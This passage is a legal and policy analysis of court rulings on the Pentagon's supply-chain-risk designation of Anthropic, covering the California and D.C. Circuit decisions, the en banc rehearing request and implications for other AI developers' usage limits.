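Anthropic's win in California removed what was probably the most expensive part of the ban, but its loss in Washington keeps it out of defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the § 4713 order as active and to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Claude. A software firm that works for both the navy and a bank can use Claude for the bank, but it would need another model for the navy and a way to show which one its engineers had used.

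It is not always clear when contractors may use Claude. In the California case, the Justice Department said a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But that assurance concerned the § 3252 designation, which Lin later set aside, and a cautious contractor may drop Claude rather than rely on it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create this problem.

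Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November despite the designation. The listing doesn't show how much more the company might have been worth without the ban.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc, meaning before all its active judges instead of a three-judge panel. The government filed its opposition on 18 November. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

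Full courts rarely agree to rehear a panel's decision, but this request has a better chance than most because it concerns a law that courts have hardly interpreted and the panel was divided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such panels, but not how many similar requests it turned down.

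The meaning of "manipulate" is likely to be central. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Even if the judges at a rehearing accepted Anthropic's reading, they could reach the same outcome by deferring to Hegseth's assessment of the danger.

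### What other developers can take from it

A developer can still refuse to drop its limits. Neither court forced Anthropic to do so, and the government never carried out its threat to compel the company. Both rulings allow the Pentagon to buy from another company instead. While the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, the Pentagon can also exclude the developer from other companies' defence contracts, even if the developer has been open and meant no harm.

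The decision could affect companies well beyond Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under Katsas's reading, the ordinary safeguards in the ChatGPT that OpenAI supplied to GenAI.mil also count as manipulation, and perhaps software that stops a drone from flying near an airport does too. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But if courts defer heavily to those findings, developers depend mostly on the Pentagon choosing not to use its power to exclude them.

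It is unclear whether a limit that exists only in a contract would count. The majority relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms through training, so a developer might be legally safer if it wrote a ban into the contract but trained the model to comply with everything. That would perversely discourage trained refusals, which are among the few safeguards that still work on a classified network.

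Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons or whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be lawful. Congress could settle both questions by passing a law.

Neither of the two limits was specifically about nuclear command, and the ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not cover using AI to advise a president. Even if Anthropic had won the dispute completely, its contract would have allowed that use unless another term forbade it.
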